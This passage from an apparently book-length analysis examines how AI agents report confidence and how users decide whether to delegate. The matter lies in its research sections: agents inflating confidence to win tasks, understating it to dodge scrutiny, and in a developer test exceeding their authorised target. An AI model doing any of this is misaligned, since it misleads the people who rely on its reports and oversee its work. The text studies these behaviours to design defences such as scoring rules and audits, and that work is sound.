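Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem has persisted. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports tests from October 2026 in which models read descriptions of command-line tasks and predicted their success before starting. All of them were overconfident. On the easier of two benchmarks, the gap between predicted and actual success was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. On the harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models'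 predictions fell less than their success rates did. Because the gaps differ so much between models, a discount learned for one model's predictions won't suit another's. Asking a model after it has finished the work doesn't solve the problem either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had finished its tasks estimated its success rate at 77% when the true rate was 22%.

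The developer knows things that the model may not, such as the exact version, the safeguards around it and the results of internal tests, but it also has a product to sell. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tells users that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Its evidence includes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. These figures are far more useful than an adjective alone, but OpenAI mentions the condition "without production safeguards" only for the older model, so it is unclear whether it tested both in the same way. A rate of 0% should also be reported with the number of runs. After 100 runs without a violation, the true rate could still be about 3%, which matters to someone who delegates thousands of tasks.

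An outside tester has less reason than the developer to make the product look good, but usually has less time and access. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR assessed whether the model would speed up AI research at Anthropic, so the results were not meant to help an accountant decide whether to let the model file tax returns.

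Evaluators with greater access can also face restrictions on what they publish. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) mentions critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Their concern is reasonable, but an outside test with disclosed gaps still gives readers more information than an internal test with undisclosed ones.

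The six entries can come from different sources. The developer is best placed to supply the version, tools and permissions, and an outside tester to supply the success rate and look for known failures. The model can flag a particular task as doubtful, provided the user discounts its optimism. None of them can supply a record on the user's own work, so a small trial is worth running, as Ruth's agent did with 20,000 records. Twenty representative tasks are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since 16 successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. But that result would still cast serious doubt on a claim of 95%.

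## Reporting confidence in each answer

A confidence report is about the current task, while a capability statement covers a whole kind of task. The model estimates how likely its answer is to be right, the model or the software around it turns that estimate into a number or a phrase, and a person reads the result and decides whether to rely on the answer. Information can be lost at every stage, even after an accurate number is on the screen.

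### From estimate to report

The estimate usually comes either from a model's internal scores or from asking the model. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, used both methods. For visual puzzles they took the scores of DCNet, a neural network that gives each of eight possible answers a raw score z. The softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

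p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_8)].

Softmax's outputs add up to one, as probabilities do, but that doesn't make them match how often the answers are correct. One way to correct this is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant chosen so that the outputs fit past results. With only two possible answers, scored 2 and 0, softmax gives the first 88%. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers that to 73% without changing which answer the network picks. Cohen and colleagues applied no such correction to the percentages they showed people.

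Researchers asked ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each answer option for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Any chat model can be asked this, but ChatGPT-5 often reported very high confidence in wrong answers, so its reports did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Even a good estimate can lose detail when someone expresses it. The table shows an invented agent that answers 400 questions, 100 at each of four confidence levels.

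| Model's estimate | Answers right, out of 100 | Report in tenths | Report in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 91 | 9 out of 10 | Very likely |
| 86% | 78 | 9 out of 10 | Very likely |
| 72% | 64 | 7 out of 10 | Likely |
| 58% | 55 | 6 out of 10 | Likely |

The agent's confidence estimates are slightly too high. A user who delegates only tasks with at least a 70% chance of success, and who trusted these estimates, would wrongly hand over the tasks reported at 72%. A log of past results would fix this by showing that the agent succeeds at about 64% of the tasks it reports at 72%.

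A log can't recover the distinctions lost to rounding. Suppose a failure would destroy something, so the user's threshold for delegating is 90%. She should delegate only the tasks in the top row, but "9 out of 10" covers the top two rows, which together come out right 84.5% of the time, so she has to keep or delegate all 200 tasks together. Words are even coarser than rounded numbers. A user with a 60% threshold should delegate the third row and keep the fourth, but both are reported as "likely". Readers also differ in what number they take the word to mean.

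### Following the number without gaining from it

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use a model's confidence reports when the numbers are accurate. They recruited 72 people online to predict, from census data, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gained 5 cents for a right final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. On each of 40 profiles, they made their own prediction, saw some information from a model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. Half of them also saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that the model's probabilities matched its results.

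When people saw confidence reports, they switched to the model's answer more often if its confidence was above 80%. Without the reports, they switched about equally often whatever the model's confidence. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the model's prediction, which is closer to handing a task to an agent. But the reports did not make the final answers more accurate.

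Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model struggled with the same cases, which the National Academies' committee also gives as a reason calibration may not help. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was ahead at every level of confidence. In an invented example that fits those averages, the model gets 90% of the easy half of the cases right and 60% of the hard half, while the person gets 75% and 55%. A person who always follows the model gets 75% right overall, while one who overrules it on the hard half, where its confidence is low, gets 72.5%. If the person could get 75% of the hard cases right, overruling the model there would raise the total to 82.5%. In the study, people and the model already agreed on most easy cases, so relying on the model more changed few answers.

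Zhang and colleagues tried to give people an advantage over the model by hiding marital status from it in some conditions and telling participants they had done so. This made little difference, probably because the model was still 83% accurate on ordinary test data without marital status, compared with 84% with it. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

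### When the reports are ten points out

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's confidence scores are wrong. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with an AI's answer and confidence score. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only its average confidence differed. In the first experiment, 126 people received no help in judging the scores. In the second, another 126 were told before ten practice tasks whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also saw whether each practice answer was right and, at the end, how accurate the AI had been. Everyone then did 30 more tasks without feedback.

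| AI's average report | AI's answers right | Gain over people's first answers, no warning | Gain with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 70% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

When the AI's confidence scores were off by an average of ten points in either direction, people lost roughly 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Without help, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident, while most thought the scores were about right.

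The warning and feedback raised recognition to about 75%, and people rightly trusted the scores less. They also trusted the AI's answers less, although those were as accurate as before. People with the overconfident AI adopted 46% of its advice, down from 70%. They accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Participants with the underconfident AI had learned that it was more accurate than its scores indicated, but they still trusted its answers less than unwarned participants did and did not adopt significantly more of them.

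The participants didn't manage to discount the inflated reports, though this is possible in principle, and the wording of the warning may be part of the reason. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who applied the example literally would have subtracted too much. Participants could have worked out the true gap from the practice feedback, but ten tasks are not many for that.

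A protocol should therefore correct a confidence score before anyone sees it, rather than attach a warning to a wrong one. The well-calibrated groups gained about 12 points without doing any arithmetic. Li and colleagues also regard calibrated scores as the fundamental solution, though they want users to know when a score is unreliable.

### Confidence that nobody reported

People form an impression of an AI's confidence even when designers leave out a score they can't calibrate. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) describes seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 people watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident it seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. They relied on cues that are reasonable for judging another person's state of mind. They inferred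 more confidence when the agent answered quickly, when it was right, and, on trials it got right, when the pattern was easier to see.

Participants believed they were watching another person in some blocks and a robot in others. The same statistical rules generated both agents' choices, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46. The difference appeared again with a "computer algorithm" in place of the robot and with general-knowledge questions, but not when the task was to recognise emotions. People also took more advice from an algorithm than from a person who performed equally well. In the last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm score 79% and another 54%. When both then scored 65%, participants still rated the first as more confident.

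Response speed is a poor guide to a language model's confidence, since a busy server slows down a sure answer as much as a doubtful one. Fast answers still tend to look confident, and leaving out the confidence score removes a correction to that misleading impression.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how people respond to bare answers that are wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because the model almost always got them wrong, so the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Newer models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question.

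In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with it. Across the conditions that didn't pay for accuracy, access to the AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Only the second main study measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with AI. People with AI often gave up answers they would have got right alone and were much more confident in the answers they gave instead.

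Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the same study, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those with access to the AI asked it slightly less often and were right 17% of the time, up from 10% without payments. They still declined only 2% of the questions, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without AI lost about 1 cent under the same payments. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the share of declined answers again fell almost to zero when no money was at stake.

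IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro, points out that the experiments tested no safeguards such as uncertainty labels or links to sources. A "20%" label on each answer might have changed the results substantially, or people might have ignored it. The AI in these experiments was wrong almost every time, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

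### Probabilities compared with explanations

Many systems justify an answer in words instead of giving a number. Cohen and colleagues compared the two in experiments with university students, mostly in science and engineering, who earned money for each right answer.

The main experiment used RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver picks one of eight images to complete a pattern. Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people equally among five conditions: no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with a written explanation, the answer with a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the network's score, and the answer with a probability for each option. Everyone attempted ten hard puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. People working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

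The groups differed more when the AI was wrong. Cohen and colleagues define recovery as rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the right one. People shown written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people shown probabilities recovered from 37.5%. With 20 people in each group and four errors per person, that is 13 of 80 errors versus 30 of 80.

Those two figures were part of a bolder claim in the first version of the paper, *The Persuasion Paradox*. Its abstract stated that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI", according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). A revision on 18 August 2026 kept the recovery rates, changed the title and dropped the word "persuasion". In the revision, the test across all four kinds of AI support gives p = .055, which narrowly misses the usual .05 cut-off. If the kind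 of support made no difference, differences at least this large would turn up about 5.5% of the time. The revised conclusion is that no form of support works best on every task.

The revised reading is better, and there are reasons for caution besides the p-value. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet. Cohen and colleagues chose ten puzzles for each condition to get six right answers and four wrong ones. The two groups therefore saw different models' mistakes and probably some different puzzles, and DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The probability display also showed how likely each of the other seven answers was, which gave anyone who doubted the top answer a second candidate. The comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of the explanation.

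The LSAT experiment gave nearly the opposite result. Eighty people answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again wrong on four of them. The expert explanations in the table drew on a commercial preparation guide.

| Task and support | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
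| RAVEN, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Final accuracy is 0.6 times the first column plus 0.4 times the second, because the AI was right on six questions in ten. On the LSAT, the AI's explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than any other support, and the group that saw them was the only one to beat the AI's own 60%. The evidence on recovery is a little weaker than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error. Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

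The RAVEN result also depends on the weights. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the explanation group would overtake the probability group once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time, because there would be fewer errors to catch. Recovery matters most when the AI is often wrong or its errors have serious consequences.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped on the LSAT task but not the visual one because an LSAT explanation is in the same medium as the problem. If the explanation claims that an argument rests on some assumption, the reader can check the passage. With a visual pattern, the reader has to translate the verbal explanation back into shapes before testing it. SmarterArticles connects this with a 2023 paper by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who studied 731 people solving mazes with a simulated AI. They argued that people weigh the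 effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain, so explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier.

The instructions to the models may also have mattered. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every LSAT option, but asked Claude to explain only its best choice on the puzzles. An explanation that covers the rejected options gives readers information they can use to disagree with the model's choice. The models and the quality of the probabilities also differed between the two experiments, so the data can't identify the cause.

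In a smaller study, 27 students answered each RAVEN puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation or heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, while average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed little, from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation or heatmap, confidence rose to 3.81 but accuracy did not improve, at 48.8%.

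*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness did not significantly change people's confidence or how often they agreed with the AI. Zhang and colleagues also tested bar charts showing how each fact about a person affected the model's prediction. They found no effect on reliance, but only nine people saw the charts.

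People don't make full use of probabilities. For the RAVEN group that saw them, Cohen and colleagues applied a fixed rule, using the AI's answer if it led the runner-up by more than 10 percentage points and the person's answer otherwise. The rule scored 69.5%, while the same people deciding for themselves scored 60.5%, even though the rule used only information they could see on the screen. The comparison covers only 20 people and ten puzzles, but Cohen and colleagues set the 10-point margin before looking at how people had performed.

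### What a protocol should fix

The parties should agree on a numerical scale that is fine enough near the user's delegation threshold. Steps of 10 percentage points are enough for a threshold of 70%, but a threshold of 90% needs a scale that separates 86% from 94%. Much finer steps would be hard to check, because even 100 answers reported at 80% establish the true accuracy only to within about 8 points either way. The software that keeps the log should correct the model's raw estimates and show the user the corrected figures. A correction learned from honest reports will fail if the agent starts deliberately inflating its confidence.

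An agent should also state what event each number refers to and where the number came from. The "85%" from Ruth's agent was useful because success meant passing every check by 6 pm on Sunday. A good report might read, "80% that this fix passes review; 41 of the last 50 fixes reported at 80% passed." If the agent has no such record, it should say so. If a protocol must use words instead of numbers, it should define each word as a range of probabilities.

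A confidence report has to arrive before the decision it informs. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could use a confidence score to delegate before they saw the answer, so an agent can send one before starting work. Later updates are useful when they add new information, such as that the new database rejected 12,000 records. They shouldn't automatically replace the first estimate, because Barkan and colleagues found that some models grew more overconfident as they worked.

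When an AI advises and a person decides, there is a case for asking the person to answer first, so that they have something to weigh the advice against. In Cohen and colleagues' three-stage study, people who were least sure of their own answer switched to a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were most sure. But Li and colleagues' participants also answered first, and the overconfident AI still misled them. None of these experiments directly compared answering before seeing the advice with answering after, so the extra step is easiest to justify for high-stakes decisions.

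The protocol also needs to let the AI decline to answer and let the person decline the AI's answer. Hiding a doubtful answer until the person asks for it would probably not help much on its own, since participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study asked for the AI's answer on about five out of six questions. Showing the low confidence report first, and letting the AI reply "no reliable answer", seems more promising, though none of these studies tested this.

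The agent should include an explanation with its confidence number when the person can check the explanation against something at hand, such as a passage of text, a test log or a row in a database. The explanation should also give the case for the main alternative, so that a reader who rejects the first answer has another to consider. If checking the explanation would take as long as doing the task, the agent should give the number alone and offer the reasons on request.

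## Incentives to misreport confidence

The errors in confidence reports described so far came mostly from bad estimates. But an agent that gains from being used also has a reason to report more confidence than its own estimate supports, and it can change its reports when the user changes how she interprets them.

Economists studied this problem long before language models existed. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analysed cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that the receiver can't check before acting. It showed that such messages carry less information as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, and eventually carry none. A dealer who earns the same commission on every car will call every car reliable, so the buyer learns nothing from the claim. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how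 a signal can be believable even when interests diverge. Sending it must take money or effort, and must take less for senders who have the quality in question than for those who lack it. In Spence's example, a degree takes able workers less effort, so employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

An agent can write "90% confident" as easily as "40% confident", so the number alone is weak evidence of the agent's actual confidence. Careful presentation used to be more informative, because a tidy, well-documented program usually took some work to produce. Hila (2026) points out in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that AI output can look competent without being accurate, which shifts the work of checking onto the user.

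### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues built their formula for the delegation threshold into a game played over several rounds.

1. The agent privately learns its chance of success on the task, which is high for an easy task and low for a hard one.
2. The agent reports "high" or "low" to the user.
3. The user either pays the fee and delegates, or does the task herself.
4. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise she learns nothing about how it would have done.
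5. She revises her opinion of the agent, and the next round begins.

The agent collects the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails at the task. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one sends whichever report brings in the most fees over time. She also doesn't know the agent's ability, meaning how often its tasks are easy for it. Every agent knows its own chances exactly, so a false report can only come from the incentive to mislead. Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds, with a user who considers only the current round's payoff and so never delegates just to test the agent.

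### Why honest reporting breaks down

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on, given what the other is doing. To see why honest reporting can't be part of one, suppose agents succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and the user has a threshold of 70% and believes every report.

A report of high confidence convinces the user that the task is easy, so she delegates it and expects a failure one time in ten. If the agent fails, she blames bad luck, since any agent with an easy task would fail equally often, and her opinion of its honesty doesn't change. A strategic agent with a hard task earns nothing this round if it truthfully reports low confidence. If it reports high confidence, it earns the fee, and although it will probably fail, the failure won't count against it later. Every strategic agent therefore bluffs, and the user's belief in the reports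 turns out to be false. An agent that she would never hire has no reason to bluff, but its honesty doesn't help her because she doesn't act on its reports.

This argument is weaker when the user keeps a long record. Over 50 reports of "high" confidence, an honest agent would succeed about 45 times. If 60% of its tasks were easy, an agent that always reported "high" would succeed about 35 times, too few to be explained by luck. Two rounds are too few for the user to detect this difference, so the result applies best to new agents and rare kinds of task. An agent that bluffed only occasionally could go unnoticed for longer.

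### When a high report is still worth acting on

A user who expects bluffing can still gain from high reports if enough of them come from easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues measure this with a trust index, the odds that a high report comes from an easy task when strategic agents bluff on every hard one:

Ψ = a / [(1 − h)(1 − a)].

Here a is expected ability, the share of tasks the user expects to be easy for the agent, and h is the probability she gives to its being honest. The top of the fraction counts easy tasks, which all agents report as high. The bottom counts hard tasks in the hands of strategic agents. She should delegate on a high report when the index is at least

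(0.7 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.7) = 1.5.

At that value, the high reports include three easy tasks for every two hard ones, and their combined success rate is exactly 70%. The table shows two cases of 100 tasks each.

| | h = 0.5, a = 0.6 | h = 0.1, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks reported high | 60 | 50 |
| Hard tasks reported high | 20 | 45 |
| Trust index | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Success rate after a high report | 77.5% | 66.3% |
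| Best response to a high report | Delegate | Do it herself |
| User's total if every agent were honest | 720 | 700 |
| User's total if she believes every report | 660 | 565 |
| User's total if she allows for bluffing | 660 | 600 |

The totals use the earlier payoffs. She gets 6 for each task she does herself, or 600 in total without an agent. Delegating yields an average of 8 for an easy task and 3 for a hard one. In the left-hand case, bluffing halves her gain from the agent, from 120 to 60, even though she makes the best possible use of the reports. In the right-hand case, believing the reports leaves her worse off than having no agent. If she allows for the bluffing, she avoids that loss but misses out on the 100 units that honest reports would have earned her.

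### How reputation restrains bluffing

Once the user expects bluffing, the agent can lose future work by failing. In the left-hand case, for example, an able agent might find 80% of tasks easy and a weak one 20%, and the user might think the agent is able with probability two thirds. If strategic agents always bluff, she updates her opinion by Bayes' rule as follows.

| What she has seen | Belief that the agent is honest | Expected ability | Trust index |
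|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| High report, then success | 44% | 0.69 | 3.6 |
| High report, then failure | 17% | 0.51 | 1.15 |
| Low report, no delegation | 100% | 0.40 | No upper limit |

A success makes the agent look more able but slightly less honest than before the round, because strategic agents send more high reports than honest ones do. A low report proves that the agent is honest, since strategic agents never send one in this case. After a failure, the index is below 1.5 and the person stops delegating to the agent.

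A strategic agent with a hard task can report "low", which earns nothing now but secures the next fee, or bluff, which earns the current fee but leaves only a 40% chance of keeping the next. Compared with reporting "low", bluffing gains one fee now and loses an average of 0.6 of a fee later, so bluffing on every hard task is more profitable if the agent values the current fee at more than 60% of the next one.

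If the agent values the future more than that, it bluffs less often but doesn't stop, because if no strategic agent bluffed, the user would again attribute failures to bad luck and bluffing would carry no penalty. With these numbers, the agent bluffs on about 53% of hard tasks. At that rate, a failure lowers the index to exactly 1.5, and the user sometimes forgives it. Arghal and colleagues show that increasing the agent's patience further changes how often the user forgives but not how often the agent bluffs.

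Greater trust can also encourage bluffing. If the user starts out 70% confident that the agent is honest, instead of 50%, one failure leaves the index just above 1.5. The agent is then sure to receive its next fee, so it bluffs on every hard task, no matter how much weight it gives the future.

An agent could also lie by understating its confidence, because a low report keeps the user from seeing how it performs. Arghal and colleagues find that hiding easy tasks in this way can be part of an equilibrium only when the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest.

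### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested how a real system would play by giving the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it the rules, the user's opinion of it, how much weight to give the current fee, and its chance of success on the task, either 85% or 15%. It had to state the payoff it expected from each report before choosing one. Across 100 combinations of user opinion and fee weight, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks with a 15% chance of success and 98% of those with an 85% chance.

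The theory predicts more bluffing than that in many of these situations. Where the current fee had the most weight and a high report would win the user's trust, the predicted rate was 100%, but the model bluffed 72% of the time. Its stated payoffs suggest that it bluffed less because it treated a high report as having a 68% chance of leading to delegation when delegation was certain, and because it underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure.

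The 56% bluffing rate doesn't measure how often AI agents lie of their own accord. The model was told in its prompt that it was "STRATEGIC" and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and it was asked to maximise its payoff. The rate also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, with four other versions on the same grid producing rates from 62% to 86%, all above the headline figure. Arghal and colleagues warn that a provider could raise the rate through instructions the user never sees. A protocol could require the provider to disclose any instructions about how the agent reports confidence.

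In another experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances of being right. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions. In each pair, the model answered the same question once with no mention of a game and once inside the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
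| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Discrimination (average confidence when right minus when wrong) | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right among reports of 0.90 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The overconfidence gap doubled, but about two thirds of the increase came from worse answers and the rest from higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell. It still fell when they shortened the prompt, removed the limit on answer length or dropped the instruction to reason.

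The fall in discrimination matters more to a user. In the game, 56% of the model's reports were exactly 1.0, so they rarely helped a user choose among questions. With a threshold of 80%, she would be right to accept answers reported at 0.90 or more when the model was asked plainly, but wrong to accept them in the game. As with rounded reports, she can't recover the lost distinctions from a log.

### What the bluffing costs

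Arghal and colleagues also calculated that, over two rounds of the simpler game, a user who took all of the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to honest agents. Missing information accounts for 71% of that loss. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could not avoid this part, because she couldn't tell which high reports were bluffs. She could avoid the other 29% by trusting the reports less. In the right-hand case above, believing every report loses 135 units, of which 100 come from missing information and 35 from believing too much.

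The 68% loss is calculated for an idealised user, since no person took part. Arghal and colleagues measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents would always bluff in the second. They also assumed that weak agents would behave like a model that had been told it was able. In a smaller test with a different prompt, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told it was weak, so the calculation probably overstates the loss. Prompts that produced more bluffing raised the calculated loss to as much as 85%.

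Knowing that agents bluff does not always protect a user, because she can misjudge which agents she faces. If every agent is strategic, a user who believes all reports does worse than a user with no agent if fewer than 64% of agents are capable. When more than 73% are capable, the user who believes all reports does better than one who knows how agents bluff but starts with the wrong beliefs about their honesty and ability, because the latter turns down too many agents who would have done the work well.

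The result also depends on paying the agent when it is used. In practice, a company receives the fee, which would influence the model mainly through training. Arghal and colleagues cite evidence that training on human approval can produce flattery and manipulation, so this could happen without the developer intending it. How much such training inflates confidence reports is still unknown, and an experiment with one model playing an assigned role can't answer that question.

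### Users who don't check

In the Confidence Game, the user always finds out whether a delegated task succeeded, but people using AI often don't, because finding out takes work. Hila models the choice between delegating and verifying as a set of habits that change with experience. These range from accepting an answer only after working through the reasons oneself to accepting it by default unless an error is obvious. Users move between habits depending on how competent the AI seems, how noticeable its errors are, and how much effort checking takes.

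In what Hila calls throughput lock-in, a user who wants a lot of output starts with high trust, treats fluent, confident answers as signs of quality, and skips the checks. The user discovers errors late and sees little reason to change. Hila also describes users who delegate more as trust rises and then pull back when errors appear, and cautious users who come to check only high-stakes work. These patterns are plausible, but Hila offers no data on how common they are and leaves the rule for moving between habits largely unspecified.

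Skipping checks would also make bluffing more attractive. In the example above, a bluff on a hard task fails 60% of the time, and each failure costs the agent its next fee. If the user notices only half of these failures and mistakes the rest for successes, the chance of being caught falls to 30%. The agent then gains from bluffing on every hard task if the current fee is worth more than 30% of the next one.

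Hila argues that the problem is worse across a population. Each person saves effort by delegating without checking, but when everyone does so, shared standards of evidence decline. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off, and looks to institutions and shared norms to change it.

There is some evidence that people check more when the rules reward them for it. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) treat an AI's stated uncertainty as a move in a repeated interaction, where the user either accepts each recommendation or pays to verify it, in *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. When they gave users feedback after each item and scored their decisions in a pilot with 180 people, users verified more, and blind acceptance of wrong recommendations fell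 by roughly half.

That pilot introduced feedback and scoring together, so either might account for the improvement. Users who delegate real work also often lack feedback after every item. Because the AI followed a fixed rule for its signals, the pilot tests whether people respond to incentives but not whether an agent would become more honest. Doula and colleagues' approach is still worth adopting where an unnoticed error would be worse than the effort of checking.

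### Scoring the reports

The obvious way to reward honest confidence is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true estimate. The Brier score, for example, sets a penalty of (s − o)², where s is the reported probability and o is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

An agent's expected penalty is lowest when it reports its true chance of success. An agent with a 40% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 if it reports 40%, and 0.49 if it reports 90%. Overstating its confidence therefore adds 0.25 to the expected penalty, which deters the agent only if winning the task is worth less than that.

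*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an agent that receives such a score and also gains from approval. A user with a threshold of 70% wants to approve every task above it and none below. But a sharp cut-off gives an agent just below it a large reward for a small exaggeration. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the approval rule that serves the user best rewards some agents more for misreporting than for honesty.

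They also show that the user can allow for the exaggeration by setting a higher bar. Let v be the value of approval to the agent, in the same units as the penalty. She should set the bar b so that an agent exactly at her threshold would just break even by reporting it:

(b − 0.7)² = v.

If approval is worth 0.04 to the agent (v = 0.04), the bar for approval is a reported confidence of 90%. An agent with an 80% chance of success exaggerates to 90% because the penalty for doing so is only 0.01. An agent with a 60% chance would face a penalty of 0.09, so it doesn't exaggerate to 90%. As a result, all tasks with more than a 70% chance of success are approved and all those with less are rejected, even though many of the reports are false.

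This works only if the penalty is large enough. The bar can't go above 100%, so v can be at most 0.3², or 0.09. The user also needs a good estimate of v, which the agent's developer may not want to reveal. When the agent reports 90% confidence, it will succeed less than 90% of the time, so she should judge the scheme by its decisions instead of by how well calibrated the reports are.

### Auditing declined tasks

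An agent's confidence in a task can be scored only if the agent attempts it. If penalties apply only to delegated tasks, an agent can avoid them by reporting low confidence. An agent with a 90% chance of success faces an expected penalty of 0.09 if it reports honestly, but no penalty if it reports confidence so low that the user keeps the task. An agent that doesn't much need the fee might therefore prefer not to get the task.

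Lovén and Tarkoma cite a result by Yiling Chen and colleagues that scoring remains proper when the decision is fully randomised, meaning that every decision remains possible whatever the agent reports. A random audit applies the same idea to declined tasks. After the agent has reported, the user's software randomly selects one in ten declined tasks and has the agent attempt them on a copy of the data. Each audited score is multiplied by ten, so the average penalty is the same as if the agent had attempted every declined task.

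Audits can cost the user much less than bluffing does. In the left-hand case above, honest agents would leave her with 40 declined tasks. Auditing four of them costs four fees, or 4 units, while bluffing costs her 60. The audits would also reveal an agent that hides easy tasks, because too many of the tasks it reported low confidence in would succeed. Audits don't remove an agent's gain from winning a fee, so the user also needs a penalty large enough to outweigh that gain.

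### Requiring evidence and changing the pay

A protocol can ask for reports that the user can check, instead of penalizing false ones. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so, because buyers assume the worst of those who stay silent. The best sellers disclose first, which lowers buyers' opinion of the rest. The best of the remaining sellers then have a reason to disclose, and so on. Applying this to AI, Hila defines verifiable disclosure as output that makes checking easier for the user. For a coding agent, that could be a log of tests that the user can rerun.

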